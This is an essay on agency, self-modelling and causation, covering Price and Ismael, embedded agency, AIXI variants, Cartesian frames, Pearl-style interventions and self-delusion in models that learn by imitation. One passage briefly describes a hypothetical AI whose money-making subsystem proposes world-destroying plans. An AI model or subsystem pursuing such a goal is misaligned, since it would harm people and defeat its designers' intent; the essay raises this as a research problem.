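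If the objection succeeded, it would show that anything with beliefs is an agent, whether or not it has beliefs about itself. The argument from self-reference would still fail, because self-reference would have contributed nothing to that conclusion.

Ismael has a different reservation about imaginary minds that plug into the world from outside. She wants to treat agents as physical systems that evolved to exploit the opportunities their surroundings offer. A living IGUS has to take in energy to survive, and it gathers information because that helps it act. This may well explain why nearly all the observers we find in nature are agents. But Price asked what is *necessarily* true, so it doesn't matter that evolution would be unlikely to produce an IGNUS. He says similarly that if Dummett's trees are physically impossible, we can imagine them living in a simulation.

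### Ismael's reply

In her reply, Ismael agrees with Price that a self-referential observer need not be an agent in his sense, but defends her own approach to agency. She starts with thin agency and builds thick agency from it in stages, whereas Price starts with full deliberation and asks what an observer lacks.

She next adds connectedness to thin agency, which means that what a system does has to affect other things around it. If the system also represents its surroundings, and its representations affect what it does, there will be interference. Deliberation is the strategic use of this interference to change how likely various events are. It requires surroundings in which actions have predictable effects, and a good deal of internal complexity. Information has to flow in through the senses and out through movement.

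Ismael prefers this order because no single step in it is mysterious. She compares it with the notion of information. In its thinnest sense, information is a statistical connection between two physical things, which nobody finds puzzling. We can add structure to it until we reach the kind of information that a sentence carries. But trying to define the meaning of sentences directly in terms of physics would fail.

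Ismael also says that on her account the threshold from observation to agency is crossed at the first step, "in an unobjectionable way". That is true only of thin agency, which a rock has without representing anything, so thin agency doesn't require self-reference. Unlike a rock, a system that represents itself can represent some events as things it does, and Ismael says that, in a weak sense, the agent's viewpoint is forced on any such system. But an IGNUS has this viewpoint too, since it can register that its own arm went up without ever having regarded the matter as up to it.

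Ismael says that Price's angels differ from deliberating agents because they lack an external connection between what they do and the wider world, while rocks, planets and tornadoes lack an internal organisation directed at harnessing interference for their own ends. Her remark about the angels fits the ones that merely catalogue events, but Price later gave his angels an influence over their Berliners and then gave the IGNUS a body. The IGNUS therefore has the external connection, so by Ismael's own account it must fail to be an agent because it lacks the internal organisation, which is the reason Price originally gave.

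She adds that even someone who has everything agency requires may not use it, and may watch events without acting on them. Meditation teachers, for example, sometimes advise people to observe their thoughts and emotions without judging or trying to control them. Unlike an IGNUS, a meditator can stop and respond to something else, such as a ringing phone.

### Interference and the sense of an open future

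One could also doubt that interference explains the sense of an open future, even in people who are clearly agents. In *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2023) accept that it is probably part of the explanation but argue that it isn't enough.

They start with their own argument that no machine with finitely many states can predict itself in complete detail. To do that, it would need an extra part that represents the rest of the machine and calculates what the rest will do. If the extra part can affect the rest, the machine has to represent that part too, which takes another part, and so on without end. The quickest way for the machine to find out what it will do is to run. This holds for any finite machine, whatever it is for, so it does not support the idea that a failure of self-prediction is a sign of agency.

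It also allows rough predictions, which people make about themselves all the time. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller give the example of Pippa, an academic in Michigan who is considering a job in Hong Kong. She gathers a lot of information and weighs it. Her friend Janet thinks the effort is pointless because Pippa will obviously stay. During a tea break, Pippa thinks the same, for the same reasons. She then goes back to deliberating and eventually decides to stay.

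Braddon-Mitchell and Miller suggest that Pippa could predict her decision because the process in her that made the prediction was separate from the process that was deliberating. The prediction didn't influence the deliberation, although it could have influenced other things. She might have renewed an expensive visa because she expected to stay. A deliberating process can find out what it will decide only by deciding, but other processes in the same person can predict the decision, as long as they don't interfere with the deliberation. If people are divided in this way, they argue, it isn't obvious why the future should seem open to the whole person.

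They contrast this with a picture on which someone either takes the agent's stance towards herself as a whole or doesn't take it at all. A person without the stance would then be a "wanton" who merely watched her own inner processes, with a crippling sense of having no control. Pippa, however, can watch herself as Janet does and still make up her mind. If Braddon-Mitchell and Miller are right about how she does it, the part of her that predicts her decision is not the part that makes it, even though both belong to one person who is plainly an agent. So a process can observe an agent accurately from within her and still not make her decisions.

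Ismael concedes that interference doesn't explain everything about how we experience time. She welcomes their proposal to study whether people who can view their own deliberations dispassionately also experience time differently, but she thinks they underrate interference. Pippa can act on anything she knows, including her own prediction, so she could take the job in Hong Kong to prove herself wrong. Other people can predict Ismael's choices too, as her husband does when she orders in a restaurant. But she thinks she has the last word, in the sense that she is free to order something else if they tell her their prediction.

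This seems right about Pippa and Ismael in the restaurant, because both can take a prediction and do something with it for reasons of their own. The box with the red and green lights also falsifies whatever prediction it receives, but nobody would say that the box has the last word. Defying a prediction shows that someone is an agent only if she could also have gone along with it and her preference determined which she did.

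### What is left of the disagreement

Much of the dispute between Price and Ismael is about the word "agent". Both say that self-reference isn't enough for the thick kind of agency. Price says that his distinction between spectators and players probably doesn't mark a real disagreement with her.

Ismael and Price differ about what needs explaining. Ismael thinks that once we see how thick agency could develop by small steps, little mystery remains. Price thinks that trying to find out what will happen differs in kind from deciding what will happen. Both could be right, since small steps can lead to a difference in kind, as when stones piled up one at a time eventually form a wall that keeps sheep in. But an account of the steps still has to identify the one at which a system begins to select what it does because of the results. In Ismael's account that is the step to strategic use, and adding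 more self-reference does not produce it. They also disagree about why we can't affect the past. Price thinks any explanation has to mention that agents deliberate before they act.

The IGNUS raises a further question that neither of them fully answers. It can't settle its beliefs about what its body will do, because each prediction may upset the body and spoil the prediction. If that were enough to make the future seem open, the future would seem open to an IGNUS. But Ismael set out to explain what the physicist Roger Penrose described as the feeling that we can affect the future, and Price points out that an IGNUS would have no such feeling. Interference might explain why the future seems unsettled to an IGNUS, but not why Ben, thinking about Saturday, believes that what happens that evening is up to him.

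## Agents that have no model of themselves

An IGNUS models itself but does not act, so self-reference does not guarantee agency. If something could act without modelling itself, agency would not require self-reference either.

In *Embedded Agents*, the first post in their series, Demski and Garrabrant describe a man, Alexei, playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns a sequence of button presses into a sequence of pictures. Alexei is smart enough to hold the whole game in his head. If he doesn't know which game he is playing, he holds all the candidates in his head and may press some buttons just to narrow them down. He knows how each candidate would respond to any sequence of presses, and he picks the sequence he expects to score best.

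None of this requires Alexei to think about himself. His brain isn't in the game, and nothing that happens there can damage it or change how it works. As a human, he no doubt has a picture of himself, but he could play equally well without it. He is still an agent in the thick sense, because he presses buttons for the sake of the results he expects.

A program that solves sliding-tile puzzles with a mechanical arm also has no model of itself. Its model represents fifteen tiles, a gap, and the effect of each possible slide, but not the program or the arm. The program searches for a sequence of slides that puts the tiles in order and then carries it out.

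The options in the program's model have to be connected to what the system can do, but the program doesn't have to represent that connection, which may be just some wires running to the arm. Ismael might reply that self-reference is hidden in the list of slides, since a slide is useful to the program only if the program can bring it about. But if a technician swapped two of the wires, the arm would move the wrong tiles and the program couldn't work out why. A self-model would help it then, but it was already choosing slides for their results before the swap. One could still call the list of slides a self-model, but it would leave out everything Ismael's argument relies on, such as the system's own acts of representing.

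### How AIXI chooses

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical counterpart of Alexei. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. It chooses the action as follows:

1. List every computer program that takes in a sequence of actions and puts out a sequence of observations and rewards. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment.
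2. Give a program that is n bits long a weight of 2^(-n), so that simpler hypotheses count for more.
3. Discard the programs that would not have produced the percepts received so far in response to the actions taken so far.
4. For each action now available, work out the total reward that the remaining programs lead one to expect, assuming that every later action will also be the best one in light of what AIXI has seen by then.
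5. Take the action with the highest expected total.

Suppose AIXI has two buttons and only two programs remain. The second program is two bits longer than the first, so the first has four times the weight, and their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Under both programs, the left button gives a reward of 1 at every press. The right button gives nothing if the first program is correct and 3 at every press if the second is. With one press remaining, the left button gives 1 and the right button has an expected reward of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so AIXI presses left. With ten presses remaining, pressing left every time gives 10. Pressing right once and then keeping to whichever button has turned out better has an expected reward of 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 9 = 13.2, so AIXI presses right. It explores because this gives a higher expected reward, and it can calculate that without a model of itself.

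The programs on AIXI's list of hypotheses take its actions as inputs and don't model what produces them. No program could model this correctly, because no computer could carry out AIXI's calculation. For the same reason, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out, the list leaves out any world that contains a second AIXI.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that the mind is separate from the physical world. AIXI chooses as if nothing in the environment could overwrite its policy, the rule that maps a history to an action. One of its hypotheses, which are programs, might describe a piano falling on the computer that runs AIXI. But that program would have to keep accepting actions afterwards, so AIXI could represent the accident only as a long run of blank observations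 and low rewards.

Step 4 does assume that AIXI itself will go on choosing well, but this assumption is part of the formula, and AIXI can't test or revise it. The tile program also works without a self-model, and it runs on an ordinary computer, so AIXI's ability to do without one doesn't depend on its being impossible to build.

### An agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. Alexei can compare how the game would respond to different presses, because the game is a function and he supplies the input. Emmy has no such function. Her action is itself a fact about her world, and she only ever takes one, so it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others. She is also smaller than her world. Bayesian reasoning normally starts with a collection of complete hypotheses and rules out those that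 conflict with observation. Emmy can't hold even one complete hypothesis in her head, because it would have to describe her head along with everything else.

Unlike Alexei, Emmy can reason about herself and try to improve herself, so she needs some assurance that an improvement won't change her goals for the worse. She also consists of parts, which may pursue conflicting goals. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent that wants to save the world sets up a subsystem whose only aim is to make money. The subsystem may propose plans that look like ways of making money but would destroy the world.

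Self-knowledge can even make it harder to choose well. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Suppose it already knows that it will take the ten. To evaluate the five, it would naturally ask how likely each result is given that it takes the five. The probability of B given A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

If A is "I take the five" and the agent is certain that A is false, this comes to 0/0, which is undefined.

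In a stranger version of the problem, a program looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x dollars, and if I take the ten I get y dollars". If it finds a proof of one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Suppose it found a proof of "if I take the five I get 5 dollars, and if I take the ten I get 0 dollars". It would take the five and get 5 dollars, so the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. The program can therefore prove, by examining its own code, that if the statement has a proof, it is true. According to a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

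The program takes the smaller bill even though its conclusion about itself is correct. Alexei can't make this mistake, because his model of the game doesn't specify which button he will press.

*Embedded Agency* supposes that someone wants to design a system that achieves a goal in the real world. Demski and Garrabrant assume an agent that already has a goal and needs to choose, and ask what happens to it when it is part of its world. They don't argue that being part of the world, or reasoning about oneself, makes something an agent.

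Their discussion suggests that an agent inside its world will often do badly without a self-model. A robot that plans its route across a room as if it had no size can get stuck under the sofa. It needs to know its own height to avoid this, but it was already trying to cross the room without that knowledge.

### Agents that predict themselves

Wyeth and Hutter study what changes when AIXI is given a self-model. Their variant, joint AIXI, uses a single probability distribution over the whole history of alternating actions and percepts, so it predicts its own actions the same way it predicts percepts. It uses this distribution to calculate the probability of each percept given the history and the latest action, and then chooses actions that maximise expected reward, as AIXI does.

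Because joint AIXI predicts its own actions, it also treats them as evidence about its environment. Each action adds weight to the hypotheses under which that action was likely. This evidence can mislead it. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that returns each action, a 0 or a 1, as the next percept. They prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to the whole run of correct percepts shrinks towards zero, though a person would find those percepts very easy to predict.

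The result is about the worst case. No computer program could generate such a sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. The model's probabilities for the next symbol can also add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the model eventually learn to predict any deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely to hold for environments that involve chance. But joint AIXI picks its actions by their expected reward whether its predictions are good or bad.

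Joint AIXI's actions come from a calculation that none of its hypotheses can reproduce. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* constructs agents that don't have this problem. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The weighted mixture of universes splits into a self-model, which gives the probability of the agent's next action, and an environment model, which gives the probability of the next percept after that action. The agent repeatedly acts, observes the resulting percept, and updates its weights on both the action and the percept.

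The self-model can become accurate only if the mixture gives some weight to the actual universe, including the agent. This is hard to arrange because changing the hypotheses can change what the agent does, and the new hypotheses may not include its new behaviour. The paper's solution is a predictor that can reason consistently about programs that use the same predictor. Its predictions have to be self-consistent, like the newspaper's forecast for the bank.

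In the ideal version, such an agent compares all possible policies by the reward its environment model leads it to expect, and takes the best. It ignores its self-model's predictions of what it will do. The self-model comes to match the agent's policy by learning from its actions. The paper also notes that one could trivially construct an agent that behaved identically but had only one hypothesis, a fixed copy of the environment model, and so had no self-model. That agent would be uncertain about different things, which would matter if it explored to reduce its uncertainty.

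Another design in the paper does use self-prediction in choosing. It looks only one step ahead and gives each action the value

Q = expected value of (1 - γ)r + γV.

Here r is the next reward, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards, and V is the reward the agent can expect afterwards if it behaves as its self-model predicts. Suppose Ben is deciding whether to open a packet of biscuits. The best plan would be to open it and eat two, but if he predicts that he would finish the packet and feel ill, V is low for opening it, and he leaves it closed. As the self-model learns from such choices, it predicts better ones, and under further assumptions the agent ends up choosing as well as one that plans all the way ahead.

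Both designs turn predictions into action through a step that compares actions by expected reward and takes the best one. If an engineer removed that step and had the system output whatever action its self-model rated most likely, the system would still predict itself correctly. But, like Clara's angel, it would not select actions for their results.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes its agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in. If all the universes in the mixture are deterministic, each of them fixes what the agent will do next, and by taking one action the agent rules out every universe in which it takes another. Before it acts, many universes may fit everything it has seen but differ in what it does next. This is close to Ismael's observer, who has several self-consistent answers to choose from. Self-reference supplies the possible answers,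 and the agent chooses among them by reward, taking the action that leaves the most weight on universes with high rewards. Whether an agent should treat its own action as evidence in this way, or as an intervention from outside, is a separate dispute.

The paper adds self-prediction mainly because an agent may have to deal with others that are predicting it. For example, an agent playing against an exact copy of itself can learn from its own choice what the copy will choose. This makes self-prediction useful to something that already has choices to make.

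### Cartesian frames

In AIXI and its variants, the division between the agent's actions and its percepts is fixed in advance. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, presents a theory in which one can divide the same set of possible worlds between agent and environment in many ways. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a rule that assigns to each option a and environment e the world a · e that results from the two together. His first example concerns an umbrella:

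| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave it at home | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

The agent can ensure a fact if some row contains only worlds where the fact holds, because choosing that row makes the fact true whatever the environment does. It can prevent a fact if some row contains only worlds where the fact is false. A fact is controllable if the agent can both ensure and prevent it. In this frame, the agent controls whether it has an umbrella but not whether it rains.

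A fact is observable if the agent can make its choice depend on the fact in any way. More exactly, for any two options there must be an option that gives the same result as the first in worlds where the fact holds and the same result as the second in worlds where it doesn't. Rain is not observable in the table above, because no row is equivalent to carrying the umbrella only if it rains. If the agent can look out of the window first, the table gains two rows, "carry it only if it rains" and "carry it only if it is sunny", and rain becomes observable.

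Garrabrant proves that no fact is both controllable and observable if the frame contains at least one environment. Suppose an agent could both control and observe whether it has an umbrella. It would then have an option that gives the same result as leaving the umbrella at home in worlds where it has the umbrella, and the same result as carrying it in worlds where it doesn't. If the agent had an umbrella under this option, the result would match leaving it at home, so the agent would not have one. If the agent had no umbrella, the result would match carrying one, so it would have one. No such option can exist, for the same reason that no announcement can be right about the box with the red and green lights. The proof works for any controllable fact because it needs only one option under which the fact always holds and one under which it never does. A fact that an agent can observe and ensure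 but not prevent must, by a related theorem, hold in every world in the frame, so the agent's choice makes no difference to it.

The theorem resembles Price's division between Enquiry and Decision, but part of the resemblance comes from how the theory defines "observable". Ben can see the umbrella in his hand after he has decided to take it, but he can't make that decision depend on seeing its result. The theorem is about the facts that can guide a choice, and it doesn't limit what an agent can later find out about what it has done.

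Under these definitions, an "agent" with only one option oddly observes everything and controls nothing. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* compares its point of view to that of a powerless bystander. The agent's table has only one row, so any two options one picks are the same option, and the condition for observing a fact is trivially met for every fact. At the other extreme, an agent that can choose exactly which world results controls everything that could go either way and observes none of it.

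The bystander doesn't have to represent anything, though it may seem to be a perfect spectator. If someone describes a rock in the rain as an agent with one option, the rock counts as observing the weather. Similarly, one of Garrabrant's agents can "observe" whether a meteor strikes the earth before the agent is born. It has no choices to make if the meteor strikes, so it can't fail to make them depend on the meteor in the right way. This theory defines observation by what an agent's choices could depend on, and a mere observer doesn't use its representations to make choices.

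The theory also does not identify which things are agents. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) starts by assuming that an agent can choose freely from a set of acts. It treats two acts as the same if they lead to the same world in every environment, so a control panel with a hundred disconnected buttons offers only one option. This clearly tests whether a choice makes a difference, but not whether anything is choosing. Swapping the rows and columns of the umbrella table produces another legitimate frame, in which the weather is the agent and controls whether it rains. The frame must therefore leave out whatever makes the walker an agent and the weather not one. It also leaves out self-models and every other kind of representation.

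If self-modeling and control depended on each other, some cells in the table below would have to be empty. "Control" here means selecting actions in order to bring about a result, which is more than having several rows in a frame. Thermostats and bacteria are the usual test cases for the separate question of how simple a system can be and still exercise control.

| | No self-model | Self-model |
|---|---|---|
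| **No control** | A barometer on a wall | An IGNUS predicting what its own body will do |
| **Control** | AIXI, or the program that solves sliding-tile puzzles | Ben deciding whether to go to the party |

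## Intervening compared with observing

Joint AIXI ran into problems because it treated its own actions as evidence about its environment. An observer who sees an event should often draw different conclusions from it than an agent who produces it. Price uses a taste for doughnuts as an example.

Suppose that half of a population grew up in Berlin, and that 80% of them crave doughnuts as adults, compared with 20% of everyone else. For 1,000 people, the numbers are:

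| | Crave doughnuts | Don't crave them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grew up in Berlin | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Grew up elsewhere | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Of the 500 people who crave doughnuts, 400 grew up in Berlin, so observing that a stranger has the craving raises the probability that she grew up there from 50% to 80%. Now suppose an experimenter picks people at random and gives them the craving with a drug. Their cravings don't depend on where they grew up, so the probability that any one of them grew up in Berlin stays at 50%. If he could pick children at random and raise them in Berlin, 80% of them would later crave doughnuts, assuming that growing up there causes the craving.

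The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(A) for setting A from outside, as opposed to finding that A is the case. In this notation:

P(Berlin childhood | craving) = 0.8

P(Berlin childhood | do(craving)) = 0.5

P(craving | do(Berlin childhood)) = 0.8

To calculate a probability with "do" in it, one starts with a model of what causes what. One removes the mechanism that normally determines A, sets A to the chosen value, and leaves every other mechanism as it was.

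The table alone can't supply that model. Suppose parents who love doughnuts tend to move to Berlin and pass on their taste wherever they live. The table could be the same, but raising a randomly chosen child in Berlin would leave the chance of a craving at 50%.

*Making Things Happen* (2003), by the philosopher James Woodward, sets out the conditions a change must meet to count as an intervention. Suppose an experimenter uses a drug to test whether cravings make people visit bakeries. The drug must change the cravings and override their usual causes. It must not affect bakery visits by another route, for example by making people restless. And his choice of whom to drug must not be correlated with any other cause of bakery visits, as it would be if he chose people who live above a bakery.

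### Causes as an agent sees them

Menzies and Price based their 1993 account of causation on agent probabilities. An agent probability is the probability, from an agent's point of view, of one event if she brings about another. In their account, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Raising a child in Berlin counts as a cause of a later craving because it increases the chance of one from 50% to 80%. Inducing a craving doesn't cause a Berlin childhood, since it leaves the chance of one unchanged. The correlation in the table is the same in both directions, so an account that uses only correlations needs another way to tell cause from effect.

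Price returns to Damiel, one of Wenders's angels, to show that an agent and an onlooker can rightly disagree. Damiel could sensibly hope that the woman he loves will choose a doughnut, because it would be a sign that she grew up in Berlin. But it would make no sense for her to choose one in order to have grown up there, even if she had forgotten where she grew up.

An obvious complaint is that "bringing about" is already a causal notion, so the account is circular. Menzies and Price replied that a child can learn what "looks red" means from samples, without a definition. In the same way, everyone has experience from an early age of doing one thing and thereby achieving another, and can learn the notion of bringing something about from such cases.

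Woodward objected that Menzies and Price's appeal to experience was the old empiricist idea that we get the concept of cause from a special kind of experience. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, replies that he and Menzies meant "experience" in the sense used in job advertisements. A school that asks for teaching experience wants people who have taught, not people who have only watched lessons.

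Price now prefers a different answer to the charge of circularity. He wants to explain how creatures like us came to think and talk about causes, rather than define causation in terms of agency. He calls this project philosophical anthropology. An anthropologist can use causal terms to describe what these creatures do, provided the creatures don't need those terms to do it. Price admits that agency would be a poor answer to the question of what a world needs in order to contain causes, because agency is itself a special case of causation.

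This avoids the circularity, but the theory then explains less. It may explain why agents have the concept of a cause, but not what makes 80% and 50% the right answers about the experimenter's two groups.

Critics also find the account too centred on human beings. Nobody can move the earth, yet its motion around the sun causes the seasons, and there were presumably causes before there were any agents. How serious this objection is depends on how causes are supposed to depend on us. Ismael distinguishes several possibilities in *How Do Causes Depend on Us*. One is that physical patterns that don't involve people make a causal claim true, while facts about people explain why they keep track of these patterns and ignore countless others that are equally real. The earth's motion would then still have caused the seasons if nobody had ever existed. Another is that a causal claim is true only relative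 to something it leaves unstated, as "it's noon" is true relative to a time zone.

Pearl and Woodward define intervention without mentioning agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention in this sense as a suitably exogenous causal process, one that comes from outside the system under study, with no essential connection to human action. If a mistake at a flour mill put the craving drug into some randomly distributed bags, it would have the same effect as running the experiment, though nobody intended it. The encyclopedia also argues that free action can't play the role earlier theories gave it. The experimenter who chose people living above a bakery may have chosen them freely, but his results would still be misleading.

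### What an observer can work out about causes

Dummett granted his intelligent trees a thin concept of cause, but he held that we could have arrived at ours only by starting from cases in which the cause is a voluntary action. Modern statistical methods would let the trees infer more about causes than he allowed.

Suppose someone tosses two coins, and a bell rings if at least one lands heads. A tree has a long record of the three results but doesn't know how the bell works or which event came first. It notices that each coin is correlated with the bell but the coins aren't correlated with each other. Among the tosses where the bell rang, though, the coins are correlated, because whenever one shows tails, the other shows heads. If the bell influenced either coin, the coins would be correlated overall, and they aren't. So the coins must influence the bell.

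This inference assumes that no unrecorded factor influences more than one of the three things, and that no two influences cancel each other out exactly. Even with these assumptions, the method often can't determine which of several causal explanations is correct. It can't be used on the doughnut table, which has only two variables. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that observation alone identifies the causal structure only in a few cases.

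An observer can also learn from other people's experiments. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental data for someone who only reads it. They tested how much a learner could learn from such records by training a neural network to imitate an expert. The expert's world had five variables, A to E, connected differently in each episode. The expert changed each variable in turn to see how the others responded, then had to make one variable as large as possible.

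D never influenced E in the training records, even indirectly, but in the tests the strongest influence on E ran through D. The network carried out the experiments, detected the new connection, and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the best possible ones than to those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever change had produced the highest value. In a larger version with ten variables, it learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even for sets of five that had not appeared in training.

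However, the network had to experiment during the test, because watching was not enough. It had learned from the records how to find out what causes what, but it still had to apply this method to each new world. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples of a game in which an object's colour, shape or texture determines whether it earns a reward. The examples covered only two of these features. Chinchilla could then discover by experiment when the third feature determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

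The causal structures in these experiments were small and contained no loops, and Lampinen and colleagues expected that systems trained by acting would generally do better. Speed is one reason to expect this. *Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* (2026) compares two strategies in a simulation where a language model has to identify which factors produce a result. The model either switches factors on and off or waits for them to change. Acting reduced the delay. But when the model waited, the factors changed at random, so the changes in effect served as experiments. The model had to wait for informative changes, but it could eventually learn much the same from them.

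### Taking one's own output for evidence

A model that has learned by watching can go wrong when it starts to act. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) give the example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the correct box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices that leave out what the expert was told.

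The model does well as long as it only predicts. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts the prize with certainty.

Now suppose the model chooses the box. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice as it treated the expert's, it predicts with certainty that the prize is in box 1, because the opened box contained the prize in all the records. It would be just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. The true chance of finding the prize is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

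Let h be the hidden state of the world, a the action, and o what the model sees afterwards. If the model conditions on its action, it updates its view of the hidden state by

P(h | a, o) ∝ P(h) × P(a | h) × P(o | h, a),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If it treats the action as an intervention, it uses

P(h | do(a), o) ∝ P(h) × P(o | h, a).

The second formula omits P(a | h), the probability of the action given the hidden state. This factor belongs in the calculation when the expert acts, because the expert's choice depends on where the prize is. The model's own choice doesn't depend on that, so including the factor would wrongly treat the choice as evidence of the prize's location. If the model conditions on opening box 1 and then finds the frog, the first formula gives 0 for both possibilities, which leaves no usable probabilities. The second formula correctly puts the prize in box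 2.

The error can also raise a model's confidence in a choice that has just failed. Another example from Ortega and colleagues has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that has learned all this, but doesn't know which machine is best, starts by giving each a 20% probability of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it conditions on its own choice, the probability that machine 3 is the best rises to 33%, because the model wrongly counts its choice as evidence, and this outweighs the evidence from the loss. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the probability falls to 8%.

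Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. With conditioning, the model settled mainly on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of them, it played machine 3 nineteen times and won five times. With intervening, the model switched between machines at first and ended mostly on the best one in all three runs. Six runs illustrate the error but don't measure how often it occurs, though the calculation shows why it should occur.

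Language models can make the same mistake because they predict each word from text that includes their own earlier words. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that announces cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos, and later announces cheeseburgers again. It treats its own sentence as if someone who had seen the menu wrote it. The error disappears if the model can see everything the expert saw, because its actions then add no information about the hidden facts. The error is small if the rest of the text makes those facts nearly certain.

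One remedy is to let the model act during training and then have the expert show what he would have done in its place. This requires the expert to be available throughout training. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) tests a remedy without this requirement. Its model learns to open a padlock by training on records of experts who always enter the code correctly the first time. The code has fifteen binary digits. The first ten never change, but the last five are new in every game, so the model has to guess them and may then treat its guesses as correct. Further training on the model's own attempts reduced these delusions, because those attempts show what happens when the player doesn't know the code.

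To drop the right factor, a system has to keep track of which parts of its record it produced itself. This is a small self-model, and it helps a system that acts, but it doesn't make the system choose actions for their results. The slot-machine player that treats its choices as interventions picks a machine at random, weighted by its current probabilities of each being the best, and then does what the expert would do if that machine were the best. It ends up on the best machine because the expert preferred that machine. If the expert had preferred the worst machine, the same procedure would have led the player there.

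### Kittens on a carousel

Brains seem to keep a similar record. When the motor system sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then discount sensations caused by the body's own movements. Ortega and colleagues mention the hypothesis that this is why people can't tickle themselves.

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether an animal has to produce its own movements to learn from what it sees. They used ten pairs of kittens, eight of which lived in the dark except for three hours a day in a kind of carousel. One kitten of each pair walked in a circle inside a striped drum. Bars carried the other kitten through the same movements in a small gondola, so both saw much the same things. The kitten in the gondola could move its head and legs, but this did not affect where it went.

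Held and Hein then placed the kittens on a bridge with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other, both covered by glass. In twelve trials each, the dark-reared kittens that had walked always stepped down on the shallow side, while those that had ridden chose the two sides about equally often. The kittens that had ridden also failed to stretch out their paws when lowered towards a surface. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, they behaved normally.

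The results can be explained without concluding, as many people did, that seeing depends on acting. What the passenger kittens saw made no difference to what they could do, so they may have stopped paying attention. Richard Walk and colleagues later reported that dark-reared kittens that couldn't walk about but had moving toys to watch also learned to avoid the deep side. The tests also measured whether kittens could use sight to guide their bodies, so a kitten that failed could have noticed the drop without having learned how to respond to it.

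The carousel is an early example of a yoked design, which pairs a learner who acts with one who can't. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) uses this design with people. Some participants explored freely to find out which objects cause an effect and by what rule, and each participant in the passive conditions was paired with an explorer. Six language models, including GPT-5, were also tested as explorers. The models had no passive partners, so the design can compare them with people but can't isolate what a model gains from choosing its own tests.

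### A learner driven by heat

In *Stepping down from mere appearance* (2023), their commentary on Ismael's article, the physicist Sally Shrapnel, the philosopher Peter Evans and the physicist Gerard Milburn describe in purely physical terms what a system that learns by acting might be like. Their model has actuators that act on the world, sensors that the world acts on, and a learning machine that connects the two. It gets its energy from a temperature difference, as a steam engine does, and gives off heat.

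Each time an actuator changes state, it does work on the world and on the learning machine. The learning machine simulates the sensation that should follow, and the system compares this with what the sensor registers. If the two differ, the system adjusts the learning machine's settings before the next action. Fewer errors mean less wasted energy, so a suitably built machine would drift towards settings that predict its sensations well. These settings amount to a causal model of the parts of the world the system can affect.

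For this to work, the system has to match each sensation to the action that went with it. Shrapnel and colleagues argue that this matching gives the system an order in time without a separate clock. The matching would work equally well if the actions came at random times.

They consider what would happen if the system stopped using its actuators and only watched. It might conceivably infer some causes statistically, as a tree might with the coins and the bell, but they think this would be extremely difficult in a complex environment. They conclude that any model the system builds will be shaped by its own actions, which supports Ismael's claim that a system in the world can't describe the world as if from outside.

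Shrapnel and colleagues call the system an agent and say that it can use its model to bring about effects it desires. But the learning process they describe doesn't require desires. The system would learn in the same way if a random process triggered its actuators. It would then constantly intervene and predict the results of its interventions, without ever acting for the sake of those results.

### Why we can't affect the past

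People can use a Berlin childhood to produce a craving, but not the reverse. Price explains this asymmetry by the agent's own direction in time. Someone who induces a craving in a person acts before the craving begins, and her action replaces whatever usually leads to one, which breaks the connection with where the person grew up. Someone who raises a child in Berlin also acts beforehand, but the craving comes later, so the connection survives.

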